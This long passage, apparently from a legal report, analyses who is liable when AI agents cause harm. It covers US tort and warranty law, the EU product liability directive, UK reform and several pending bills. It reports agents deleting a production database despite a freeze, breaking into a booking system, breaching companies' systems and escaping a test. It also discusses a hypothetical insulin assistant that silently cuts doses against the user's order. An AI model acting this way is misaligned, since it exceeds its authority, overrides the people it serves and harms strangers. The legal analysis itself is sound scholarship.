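Courts disagree about lost data. In *Mentis Sciences v. Pittsburgh Networks*, an engineering firm said it had to repeat "massively expensive" tests to recreate lost data and could not bid for projects potentially worth millions. The Supreme Court of New Hampshire (2020) held that the economic loss rule barred its negligence claim. A judge took the opposite view in a ransomware case described in *Negligence* (2026). The plaintiff had paid a ransom to avoid losing critical data permanently, and the judge agreed that deleting valuable data is "destruction of property".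 He distinguished cases in which outsiders had seen a company's data but the company still had it.

The second view seems better for a deleted database, which its owner has lost as completely as if someone had burned the paper files. But it might not help PocketOS much. The company got its data back, so most of its loss was two days of disruption. That looks more like an Illinois case described in White and Williams' *Economic Loss Doctrine Limits Recovery in Illinois Cyberattack Litigation*, in which a business lost profits because a cyberattack had cut it off from its software. The court dismissed the tort claims and kept the contract claim. (European law is kinder to consumers who lose data.)

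### Warranties and terms of service

In contract, the user can rely on the seller's promises. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, a seller's factual statement or promise about goods creates an *express warranty* if it becomes part of the bargain. The law also implies a warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, unless the seller disclaims it. These rules apply to the insulin pump, but whether they apply to a hosted agent is about as uncertain as whether the agent is a product. Ordinary contract law would enforce an express promise either way.

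OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution would be difficult to enforce as express warranties because they state aims rather than guarantees. Many users have also never read them, which makes it hard to argue that they formed part of a bargain. Statements about a particular feature are more promising as grounds for a warranty claim. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that "can stop" actions that "could alter or destroy production environments". Cursor could reply that "can" does not mean "always will", but a customer choosing a coding agent might well rely on that sentence, whereas few would rely on a general aspiration to be helpful.

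The terms of service may remove most of a warranty's protection. They can disclaim implied warranties, exclude *consequential damages* (losses that follow indirectly from the breach, such as lost business) and cap other damages. If an agent costs $20 a month and its terms limit liability to a year's fees, a customer who loses $50,000 because the agent deleted his records could recover at most $240. The New Hampshire court in *Mentis* enforced an exclusion of consequential damages and treated even the cost of recreating the data as consequential.

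Courts are less willing to enforce liability exclusions against injured people than against businesses. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a clause that excludes consequential damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumptively unconscionable, but an exclusion for commercial losses is usually valid. The pump user could probably overcome such an exclusion, but PocketOS probably could not. Some American bills would restrict these clauses.

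Delta Air Lines' suit against the security company CrowdStrike shows which claims may survive the economic loss rule. A faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024 crashed more than 8 million computers, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. In May 2025 a Georgia judge applied the rule to much of the case, reasoning that two sophisticated companies could have avoided it by contract, as Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports. But she let Delta proceed with claims for computer trespass and gross negligence, because Delta alleged that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). CrowdStrike maintains that any damages would be in the single-digit millions. A customer whose agent ignored a freeze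 could make a similar argument if the developer had never tested whether the agent obeyed one.

PocketOS's customers are in a worse position. They had no contract with Cursor, and their losses were business losses. They could sue PocketOS under their contracts, and PocketOS could then try to pass the cost on to Cursor and Railway, subject to any limits on liability it had agreed to with them.

### Harm to strangers

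AI agents have harmed some people who were not using AI. Axios reports that a man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly broke into the booking system and removed somebody else, which he had not asked it to do.

In other incidents, no user had asked for anything of the kind. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said its models had breached three companies' systems since April 2026, and Meta said one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Meta blamed an outside tester, Irregular, for accidentally giving the model internet access. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he does not plan to sue.

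A victim like Hugging Face has no relevant contract with the developer, so no terms of service cap its claim, but it also has no warranty and must rely mainly on tort law. The federal hacking statute requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish it when a program enters a system that no person told it to enter.

In negligence, the victim would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm. Each disclosed breach makes the next one easier to foresee. A plaintiff could criticise how the company contained the agent and how long it took to notice the escape, which was days according to one complaint. The economic loss rule remains an obstacle, since a breached company mostly pays for investigations and repairs to its systems. It would have a better argument for property damage if its data had been deleted or corrupted.

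Product liability does not require a contract, but it covers only products that someone has sold or distributed, so it does not cover a model that escapes from its developer's internal test. The claim fits the gym booking better, because somebody had supplied the man with the agent he was using. The person who lost her place would still have to show that the agent was defective and that she suffered a loss the law recognises, and a missed class probably doesn't qualify.

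Abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, can carry strict liability even without a defect. Under the current Restatement of Torts, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. A developer's admission that it cannot reliably contain its models helps to establish the first condition. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is still adequate if care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main tort for developing and releasing large models. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful. He is probably right for now, because the break-ins have mostly exposed or disrupted computer systems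 rather than caused the physical harm that the rule requires.

A lawsuit filed on 12 November 2026 avoids many of these difficulties by not seeking compensation. Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists incidents including access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems,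 and from letting AI systems conduct research into such systems autonomously.

The groups do not have to trace a particular victim's loss to a particular defect, but California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property themselves. The state's highest court held in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it diverted resources to respond to the practice it is challenging. A judge may also doubt that a trial court should decide how fast an industry develops.

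*Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled the day after the nonprofits filed. No ruling appears to have followed by early December. In September, Florida asked for a narrower order that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models until it had additional safeguards.

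## European and international rules

People injured by AI systems in the European Union will soon have less to prove than most American plaintiffs. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the EU market, or that a business first puts into use there, after 8 December 2026. A correction in May changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 directive that it replaces, but a software update that substantially modifies an older product, such as an insulin pump, may bring that product under the new rules.

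Because a directive works through national law, each of the 27 member states must write this one into its own legislation. With a few exceptions, they may not make the rules stricter or more lenient.

### Software as a product

The directive defines products to include software, so European courts will not have to decide whether software is a product, as OpenAI and Google are still disputing in American courts. The directive also has recitals, numbered explanations that guide courts in applying its articles. Under the recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the text put forward for adoption, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system is a manufacturer.

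Information, however, is not a product. The recitals exclude the contents of e-books and media files, much as the American court did with the mushroom encyclopedia. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021, under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product.

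An assistant that only tells its user to inject 4 units could fall on either side of this line. The company would compare the dose to the newspaper's two to five hours. The user would reply that the company supplied a program that calculated badly and that, according to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution". This reply seems stronger if the user asked for a calculation. If the assistant controls the pump, the company has little basis for its comparison.

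The pump company is liable for the whole device, including a hosted assistant. The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, and the recitals give the example of a voice assistant that controls other products. The model's developer is also liable if its component was defective, unless it proves that the pump company's design or instructions caused the defect. A developer could use that defence if it built silent dose reductions because the pump company ordered them, but not if its model converts doses wrongly.

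A business that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) discusses this rule alongside JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive would not change that practice much because it covers harm to people but not lost money, as ActuIA notes. People who publish free, open-source software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their software into a pump is liable for its defects.

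### A single test of defect

American law has separate tests for defects in manufacture, design and warnings. Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect" or than the law requires. A user who received 4 units instead of 10 can therefore sue before knowing whether the cause was a miscalculation, a deliberate policy or a bad manual.

To decide whether a product is defective, courts consider all the circumstances, including its design, labelling and instructions, its foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users, and any safety rules or recalls. They ask what the public at large, rather than the individual user, may expect. The test concerns safety, not fitness for use, so departing from a user's instructions does not in itself make an AI system defective. For example, an assistant that buys a toaster instead of a kettle has made an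 error, but the error does not endanger the user.

Another listed factor is the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. According to the related recital, people may legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent "hazardous product behaviour", and a company whose product can "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for any resulting harm. Read broadly, this would make developers liable for all harm caused by unexpected behaviour. A narrower reading seems more likely to prevail, because a recital cannot change the article it explains, and under the article a product is defective only if it is less safe than people may expect. On that reading, the product must still be defective, but a company cannot avoid liability merely because its model acted unexpectedly, which is also the position under California's AB 316.

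The word "behaviour" raises a difficulty. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that the law can hold people and companies to standards of behaviour, but not products, which courts are used to judging by their static condition. To decide what counts as hazardous behaviour in an insulin assistant, a court might well start by imagining a careful nurse. It would then be close to the agent framing while applying a product statute.

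When a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", as with the smoke alarms mentioned in the recitals, courts must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. This comes close to Geistfeld's perfection tax on safety measures. But courts weigh the failure alongside many other circumstances, and an insulin pump's main purpose is arguably to deliver insulin, not to prevent damage. A separate app that only blocked dangerous doses would be more exposed to liability.

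### Whether people may expect a protective departure

No court has yet applied this test to an assistant that withholds insulin to protect its user. Much would depend on how the company presents the pump, because presentation is a listed factor. A company that advertises a pump that follows instructions exactly will find it hard to argue that the public should have expected an override. If the company instead advertises protection from low blood sugar, a pump that delivered a dangerous dose without warning will be hard to defend.

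Instructions and warnings can shape expectations only to a limited extent. Under the European Union's recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Courts will therefore have to distinguish descriptions of a product from warnings about its dangers, and the descriptions should count for much more. "This pump never delivers more than 4 units at a time" describes a kind of pump, and someone who needs larger doses can buy another. "The assistant may sometimes withhold insulin that you need" discloses a danger that the user can do little about.

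People would probably accept a pump that pauses before a dangerous dose and asks for confirmation. A pump that accepts an order for 10 units but delivers 4 without showing the change is much harder to defend, even if its predictions are usually right, because people expect a medical device to show how much medicine it has given. The recitals add that life-sustaining medical devices create particularly high expectations of safety. That helps both the user who received too little insulin and the user who passed out because the pump delivered the dose he ordered.

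Unlike in many American states, the claimant does not have to propose a reasonable alternative design. A rival pump that prompts the user first would still be useful evidence, but under the directive a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

The test also protects the pedestrian better. A weakness of Geistfeld's version of consumer expectations is that a notice to pump users might reduce the company's liability to a stranger who never saw it. The public at large includes pedestrians, so a European court has less reason to let the notice count against her.

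### Evidence and presumptions

Under the directive, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can order the company to present technical material in an understandable form. Under the recitals, the evidence can include documents that the company has to create for the purpose. The pump user could, for example, ask for a table showing how often the assistant's overrides are mistaken.

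This is a larger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, because some member states have traditionally allowed little disclosure. Testing a product through in-house lawyers may also offer less protection than it gave Workday. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that many member states do not recognise privilege for communications with in-house counsel.

A product is presumed defective if the company fails to disclose what it should, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury in question (including a rule that it keep logs), or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage. The recitals' example is an exploding glass bottle. If a user orders a dose of 10 units and the assistant delivers 4, that looks like an obvious malfunction too. The company could rebut the presumption by proving that the assistant reduced the dose on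 purpose, but it would then have to defend the policy behind the reduction.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court presumes causation. In the earlier example of proof by probabilities, there was only a 40% chance that the smaller dose had put a particular user in hospital, so without further evidence he would lose in an American court. Too little insulin typically causes very high blood sugar, so a European court would start by presuming causation. The company would try to rebut the presumption with the same statistics, and the directive does not specify how strong a rebuttal must be.

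Another presumption applies to claimants who face "excessive difficulties" because of technical or scientific complexity. They need to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The recitals mention claims that would otherwise require someone to explain the inner workings of an AI system, and they do not require the claimant to prove that the difficulty exists. The presumption will help more in countries where courts normally demand something close to certainty, because showing that a defect is likely is much easier. It may change little in Ireland, where civil claimants already win on the balance of probabilities.

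### Losses and defences

Only individuals can recover compensation under the European Union's directive. They can claim for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for suits about chatbots. They can also claim for damaged property, unless they used it exclusively for work, and for data that an AI system has destroyed or corrupted.

If an agent deletes someone's family photographs, he can recover the cost of restoring them, or nothing if he has a free backup. The directive covers a laptop used partly for work, but not data used partly for work. PocketOS would recover nothing for its erased database, because it is a company and the data was commercial. The directive also doesn't impose liability for pure economic loss, so it would not help a user whose agent had bought a Davos sponsorship. Where the directive does apply, however, terms of service cannot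 exclude or cap what the manufacturer owes.

A manufacturer can ordinarily defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It cannot use that defence when the defect comes from software still under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. If an overnight update makes the pump's assistant cut doses too readily, the company is in the same position as if it had sold the pump that way.

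Another defence protects a manufacturer if even the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect. The manufacturer's own knowledge does not matter. The relevant period includes the time in which the manufacturer still controls the product, so a risk that researchers discover in March can count against a model released in January. This defence is in tension with the recital on unexpected behaviour. A developer may argue that no test would have revealed a particular failure, and a claimant may answer that everyone knows language models sometimes fail in strange ways. Whether the defence succeeds will depend largely on whether courts define the defect as the particular failure or the general tendency.

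A claimant's own fault, such as failing to install an update, can reduce his award, but a third party's fault cannot. In *Benavides*, Tesla was liable for only a third of the compensatory damages because the driver shared the blame. In Europe, by contrast, a pedestrian could recover her full loss from the pump company even if the user had also been careless, and the company would have to recover the user's share from him under national law.

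### Transposition by the member states

Hungary was the first to transpose the directive, in December 2025, by rewriting the product liability rules in its Civil Code. Lithuania and Croatia followed in June and July 2026. Less than four months before the 9 December deadline, Reed Smith counted only these three as finished. Twelve states had draft legislation, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken initial steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

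Some states will therefore probably transpose the directive late. A directive does not generally give one private party rights against another until a state has transposed it. An injured user in one of those states would have to rely on existing national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

National laws will also differ somewhat. The directive allows states to drop the defence for undiscoverable defects, and Finland will continue to do without it. Germany keeps the defence, except for products of genetic engineering. A developer whose model failed in a way that no test could have revealed might be liable in Finland but not in Germany. Finland and Sweden also propose a less demanding version of "excessive difficulties", though Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this.

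### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

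Without it, anyone whose claim falls outside product liability has to rely on national fault rules and gets no special help with proof. Hugging Face, for example, could not use the revised product directive after OpenAI's agent broke into its systems, because it is a company. An individual victim might also be unable to use the directive, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product that it has neither placed on the market nor put into service, and a model that escapes from a test may have reached neither stage. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) connects the renewed calls for legislation with incidents of this sort, which happen before any commercial release.

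The European Parliament debated the matter in October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. The AI Act only partly answers their call, because it regulates what companies must do and does not give injured people a right to compensation. Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. The Commission does not appear to have proposed a replacement.

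### The review in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European directive. But Northern Ireland has to implement the new directive by the same deadline as the member states, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* summarises a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how English law applies to new technology. The taskforce concludes that strict liability typically covers AI only when it is part of a tangible product. That would include the insulin pump but not an assistant supplied purely as software. The taskforce also concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system's acts, in the way an employer is for an employee's, because the system is not a legal person. Lior's proposal to treat an AI system's principal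 like an employer would therefore probably need legislation in England.

The proposals in the Law Commission's *Product liability* review would close most of the gap with the EU. In a consultation that opened on 8 October 2026, the Commission provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products however companies supply them. It would also include the design features of social media platforms, which American judges have disagreed about treating as products. Claimants could recover for lost data, and a new framework would cover psychiatric harm. In cases of exceptional evidential difficulty, courts could presume a defect, subject to rebuttal, and the proposals also include a "risk-sharing mechanism". The consultation closes on 14 January 2027. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on them.

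### Who is bound when an assistant acts unexpectedly

None of these product rules helps a user whose assistant has made a contract he did not want. Suppose the pump user asks his assistant to order one box of cartridges and it orders 40. Nobody is hurt, but the pharmacy expects him to pay for the order.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed such cases in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024. A model law is not binding until a country enacts it. Under this one, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and the user cannot deny responsibility merely because the result was unexpected. But the other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user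 did not expect it.

An instruction to buy one box does not settle whether the user is bound, because the pharmacy never saw it. If 40 boxes is a plausible order from a customer stocking up, the user is bound. If the assistant had ordered 4,000, the pharmacy should have realised that something was wrong. The instruction is still evidence, though perhaps not conclusive, of what the user expected. As people learn how often agents disregard instructions, users will find it harder to argue that they could not reasonably have expected their own agents to do so.

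The reference to what the other party should have known is closer to Lord Mance's dissent in *Quoine* than to the majority's rule, under which only the programmer's actual state of mind mattered. It also avoids the difficulty of applying the majority's rule to language models.

The European Law Institute, a private body that drafts model rules like its American counterpart, published its principles and model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. These also start by attributing the assistant's acts to the consumer who uses it. But they are written with consumers in mind and put more emphasis on protecting someone whose assistant does what he could not reasonably have expected. They also cover the assistant's design, including the consumer's ability to step in before it commits him to a contract. The user with 40 boxes would probably have a better case under these rules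 than under UNCITRAL's, especially if the assistant gave him no chance to cancel.

Both texts treat the assistant as a tool with no rights or duties of its own, but the inquiry they require is much like the one in agency law. What the user could expect his assistant to do resembles actual authority, and what the seller could reasonably rely on resembles apparent authority. A court applying the product directive would have no reason to consider the seller's beliefs.

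However, agency law generally does not bind the principal to an unauthorised act unless there was apparent authority, whereas the rule in UNCITRAL's model law binds the user unless an exception applies. Under agency law, Sebastian Heyneman would have a good case for refusing to pay for the Davos sponsorship. Under the model law, he could plausibly say that he had not expected the deal, but he would also need to show that the organisers should have known that. People who sell sponsorships have little reason to be suspicious when someone agrees to buy one.

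## American bills on AI product liability

No American legislature appears to have enacted anything as broad as the European directive. California's AB 316 removes only one defence, and the American Law Institute's principles are years from completion. Several pending bills would go much further. Most of them treat an AI system as a product, but they differ on whether a company should be liable because its system injured someone, because the company was careless, or because the system did something that would be wrongful if a person did it.

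### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*) on 29 September 2025. As introduced, the bill would let injured people, businesses and attorneys general sue over AI systems in federal court under one national set of product liability rules.

The section-by-section summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* defines an AI system broadly, as any software that can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions by algorithmic methods, "whether dynamic or static". That covers an assistant that predicts low blood sugar, and probably also a pump with a fixed cap of 4 units. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system, so the pump company is a developer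 even though another company trained the model. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates one, even for personal use, so the pump user is a deployer. Read literally, the word "owns" makes him a developer too, which the sponsors almost certainly did not intend.

A plaintiff could win by proving any of the following:

- The developer was careless in designing the system.
- The developer was careless about instructions or warnings.
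- The system did not conform to an express warranty.
- The system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in a foreseeable use or misuse.

Under the bill, liability for a defective condition is strict. For a design claim, the plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not define this exception. The commentary to the Restatement (Third) uses the same phrase for very dangerous products with almost no value, such as an exploding cigar.

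The bill has no separate claim for a manufacturing defect. Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, calls the omission conspicuous and asks what "defect" means for software when one category has to cover everything. If the assistant accepts an order for 10 units and miscalculates the motor command, the user would have to prove a defective condition. The user could argue that the assistant departed from its specification, but the bill does not specify whether that is enough. The bill lets courts infer a defect from the accident, in nearly the same words as section 3 of the Restatement. That rule would apply even in states such as Texas that have not accepted section 3.

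A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, and a use that the developer intended counts as neither. Otherwise, the court must dismiss the deployer if a solvent developer is in the case. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the court may hold the deployer liable in its place. Since the definition of a deployer includes private users, a pedestrian could apparently recover from the pump's owner for a defect that a bankrupt company designed.

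The bill would change the law most for people who lose money. According to Lanphear, its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so the economic loss rule would not bar PocketOS from suing over its erased database. Developers could not enforce terms that waive a user's rights or "unreasonably" limit liability. A court would have to decide whether a $240 cap on a $50,000 loss is unreasonable, but the user would have a good argument that it is.

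The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, and it lets states give more protection. It has been in the Senate Judiciary Committee since its introduction, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Lanphear doubts it could pass as written, and recalls that a filibuster defeated an attempt to set national product liability rules about forty years ago.

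### Whether the act covers protective departures

If the user who received 4 units instead of 10 sued under the AI LEAD Act for careless design, the result would be much the same as under the Restatement. On the earlier figures, he could propose a confirmation screen as the alternative design if 60% of flagged orders were mistaken, but he would probably lose if 90% were. The exception for manifestly unreasonable designs would not help him, because the policy differs greatly from an exploding cigar in that it prevents an emergency for most of these users.

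He might avoid the problem by alleging a defective condition instead. The bill applies the alternative-design requirement to claims of careless design and does not expressly extend it to claims of defective condition. A court might extend it anyway, since plaintiffs would otherwise have little reason to plead careless design. If the court did not, he would only need to prove that a pump is unreasonably dangerous if it hides a reduced dose. He could also sue over the missing notice.

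The warranty claim is the least expected route. The bill defines an express warranty as any material "positive statement, affirmation of fact, promise, or description" relating to the system, and the user need not have read or relied on it. A company that advertises that its pump "delivers exactly what you order" would breach its warranty whenever the assistant cut a dose, however good the reason, and would owe compensation if the cut injured the user. Plaintiffs could even argue that OpenAI's Model Spec is a description of its models, and so a warranty. OpenAI could reply that the document states aims, but under the bill it could no longer object that hardly any of its users have read it.

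### Unexpected behaviour as part of the design

Illinois's SB 3502, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), borrows much of the AI LEAD Act but leaves out strict liability. Its definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in a product". If an insulin pump's AI assistant started rationing insulin because the cartridge was low, the developer could not deny that the rationing was part of the design.

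Classing an unplanned departure as a matter of design gives the plaintiff only limited help, because he must then prove that the developer knew or should have known of the danger and that there was a practical alternative that would not have made the product much less useful. SB 3502 supplements existing law, so he could still allege a manufacturing defect in the same suit.

The bill loosely joins its three grounds of liability with "and", which, read literally, would require a plaintiff to prove all three of careless design, a careless warning and a broken warranty. Its warranty rule is also narrower than the federal one, because the plaintiff must have relied on a statement about safety. "Delivers exactly what you order" is arguably a statement about obedience rather than safety. Senator Rachel Ventura introduced the bill on 5 February 2026, and there appears to have been no vote on it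 since.

### New Jersey's duty to prevent injury

New Jersey's bill A5607 would classify chatbots as products and give their providers a duty to ensure that using them "does not cause injury to a user" (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). A provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care and another business had supplied the chatbot to the user. The bill covers general-purpose and customer service chatbots as well as companion apps.

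The quoted duty refers to injury, not to a defect. If courts read it that way, it would not matter whether the system followed the user's instructions or departed from them. A provider of a chatbot that runs an insulin pump would pay when 4 units put the user in hospital and also when 10 units made him faint. The provider would then have a financial reason to find the policy that injures the fewest users, which in the earlier example was usually to ask the user. However, product liability has always required a defect, which is why a knife maker is not liable for every cut, and courts may well read the same requirement into the bill.

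The duty also protects only users. In the earlier example, counting harm to pedestrians lowered the threshold for overriding the user from 20% to about 9%. Between those figures, a company that paid only for its users' injuries would save money by having its system obey, unless ordinary tort law made it pay for pedestrians' injuries too.

A New Jersey Assembly committee approved A5607 by a vote of 5–1–1 on 19 October 2026, two weeks after its introduction. The bill is now before the Assembly Appropriations Committee and still has to pass both houses. It follows a model that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) developed with two other advocacy groups, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act*, HB 5044, contains almost the same duty. That bill went back to the House Rules Committee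 in March, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026) page.

### Overrides that the user cannot undo

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, in July 2026. The bill would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It covers general-purpose models that could kill or seriously injure people if they ran without human control, and excludes models built for one narrow task. It would cover an insulin assistant that runs on a general-purpose model, but not one trained only to calculate doses.

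The model bill would bar a developer from defending itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously, "unexpectedly or contrary to its design". The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) presents this as a way of keeping responsibility with companies rather than machines. A developer facing a design defect claim might argue that the design was sound and that the model failed to follow it, which would concede the defect in a manufacturing defect case. The clause about design stops a developer from making that argument against a design claim while denying, against a manufacturing claim, that a trained model has any design to depart from. The clause does not affect a protective departure that the developer intended, because the model then acted as designed.

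Another provision, directly relevant to protective departures, says that a court deciding whether a model is defective must consider whether people had a "genuine capacity" to understand, direct and countermand it, so that someone could have prevented the harm. The court would look at whether the operator had enough information to notice the risk and could intervene in time, given how fast the model acts and how reversible its actions are. A control that is impractical to use does not protect the developer.

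The insulin assistant that silently delivers 4 units does badly on this factor because the user cannot reverse a reduction he does not know about. If the screen shows "Delivered 4 of 10 units" with a button for the remaining 6, he can undo the override within seconds, and the factor favours the company. A button in a submenu that takes five minutes to find would be closer to the first case. The manual trim wheel on the Ethiopian Airlines flight was similarly impractical.

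Under the model bill, an override that the user cannot undo counts against the developer even if it prevents more harm than it causes. When 90% of flagged orders are mistaken, silent overriding does about a quarter as much harm as asking the user, but it leaves the user no control. If a pump instead obeys an order and a pedestrian ends up in hospital, the user's control counts in the developer's favour, because the user gave the order and could have cancelled it. This factor is not decisive, since courts would still apply the state's existing tests for defects and consider the developer's testing and safeguards. But a developer that read only this provision would conclude that obeying is legally safer when it cannot give the user a practical way to reverse an override.

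The model bill also requires developers to keep logs and records of overrides for six years, and lets courts draw adverse inferences if these records are missing. They would help the pump user find out which kind of departure he had suffered. No state appears to have enacted the model bill.

### Rhode Island's comparison with a person

Of these proposals, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) most clearly frames an AI system as an agent. It would make a developer liable, however careful the developer had been, when its AI system injured someone through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it. This would apply only if neither the user nor any business that modified the system had intended the conduct or caused it through negligence. Senator Victoria Gu, who sponsored an earlier version, described its target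 as harm "that the user never intended", according to What's Up Newp (2025).

The bill therefore applies almost entirely to cases where the system departs from the user's instructions. If the pump delivers the 10 units that the user ordered, the pedestrian has no claim under the bill, because the user intended the delivery. If it delivers 4, the court would ask whether a human helper who did the same would have been negligent. A helper who withheld more than half of a patient's insulin without telling him probably would have been, but one who said "I've given you 4, tell me if you want the rest" would have a much better defence.

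The result changes if the pump company, rather than the model's developer, decided on the override and configured the model to carry it out. The developer would then not be liable, because a business that had modified the system intended the conduct. The user would have to sue the pump company, probably under ordinary product law.

Some torts and crimes depend on the defendant's intent. For these, the bill would presume that the system had whatever state of mind a person acting similarly would have had, and the developer could not object that software has no mental states. Ayres and Balkin proposed a similar presumption.

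The developer also has two defences. It is not liable if the system met the standard of care for people who do the same job, or if the injury came from a "capabilities failure", meaning that the system fell short of what the user wanted but did nothing that would have been wrongful in a person. For example, an assistant might look for a cheaper brand of cartridge and fail to find one. The earlier version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), offered these defences only against its own strict liability rule. In H 8052 they are "absolute" and also defeat claims under the common law and existing statutes. If a pump maker showed that its assistant was as careful as a nurse, it could therefore defeat a design claim that it would lose today, even if the software could easily have taken a precaution that no nurse could.

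The 2026 version, H 8052, is wider in other respects. The 2025 bill protected only people who were not using the system, and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, along with their copies and adapted versions. H 8052 has neither limit, although its defences still refer to a "covered model", a term it no longer defines.

Neither version has become law. A House committee held H 5224 for further study on 11 February 2025 (FastDemocracy, *HB 5224*, 2025), and a Senate committee did the same with the companion bill that March (FastDemocracy, *SB 358*, 2025). LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026) lists no action after the bill's introduction on 27 February. Rhode Island elected a new legislature in November, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill.

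### Shields and federal pre-emption

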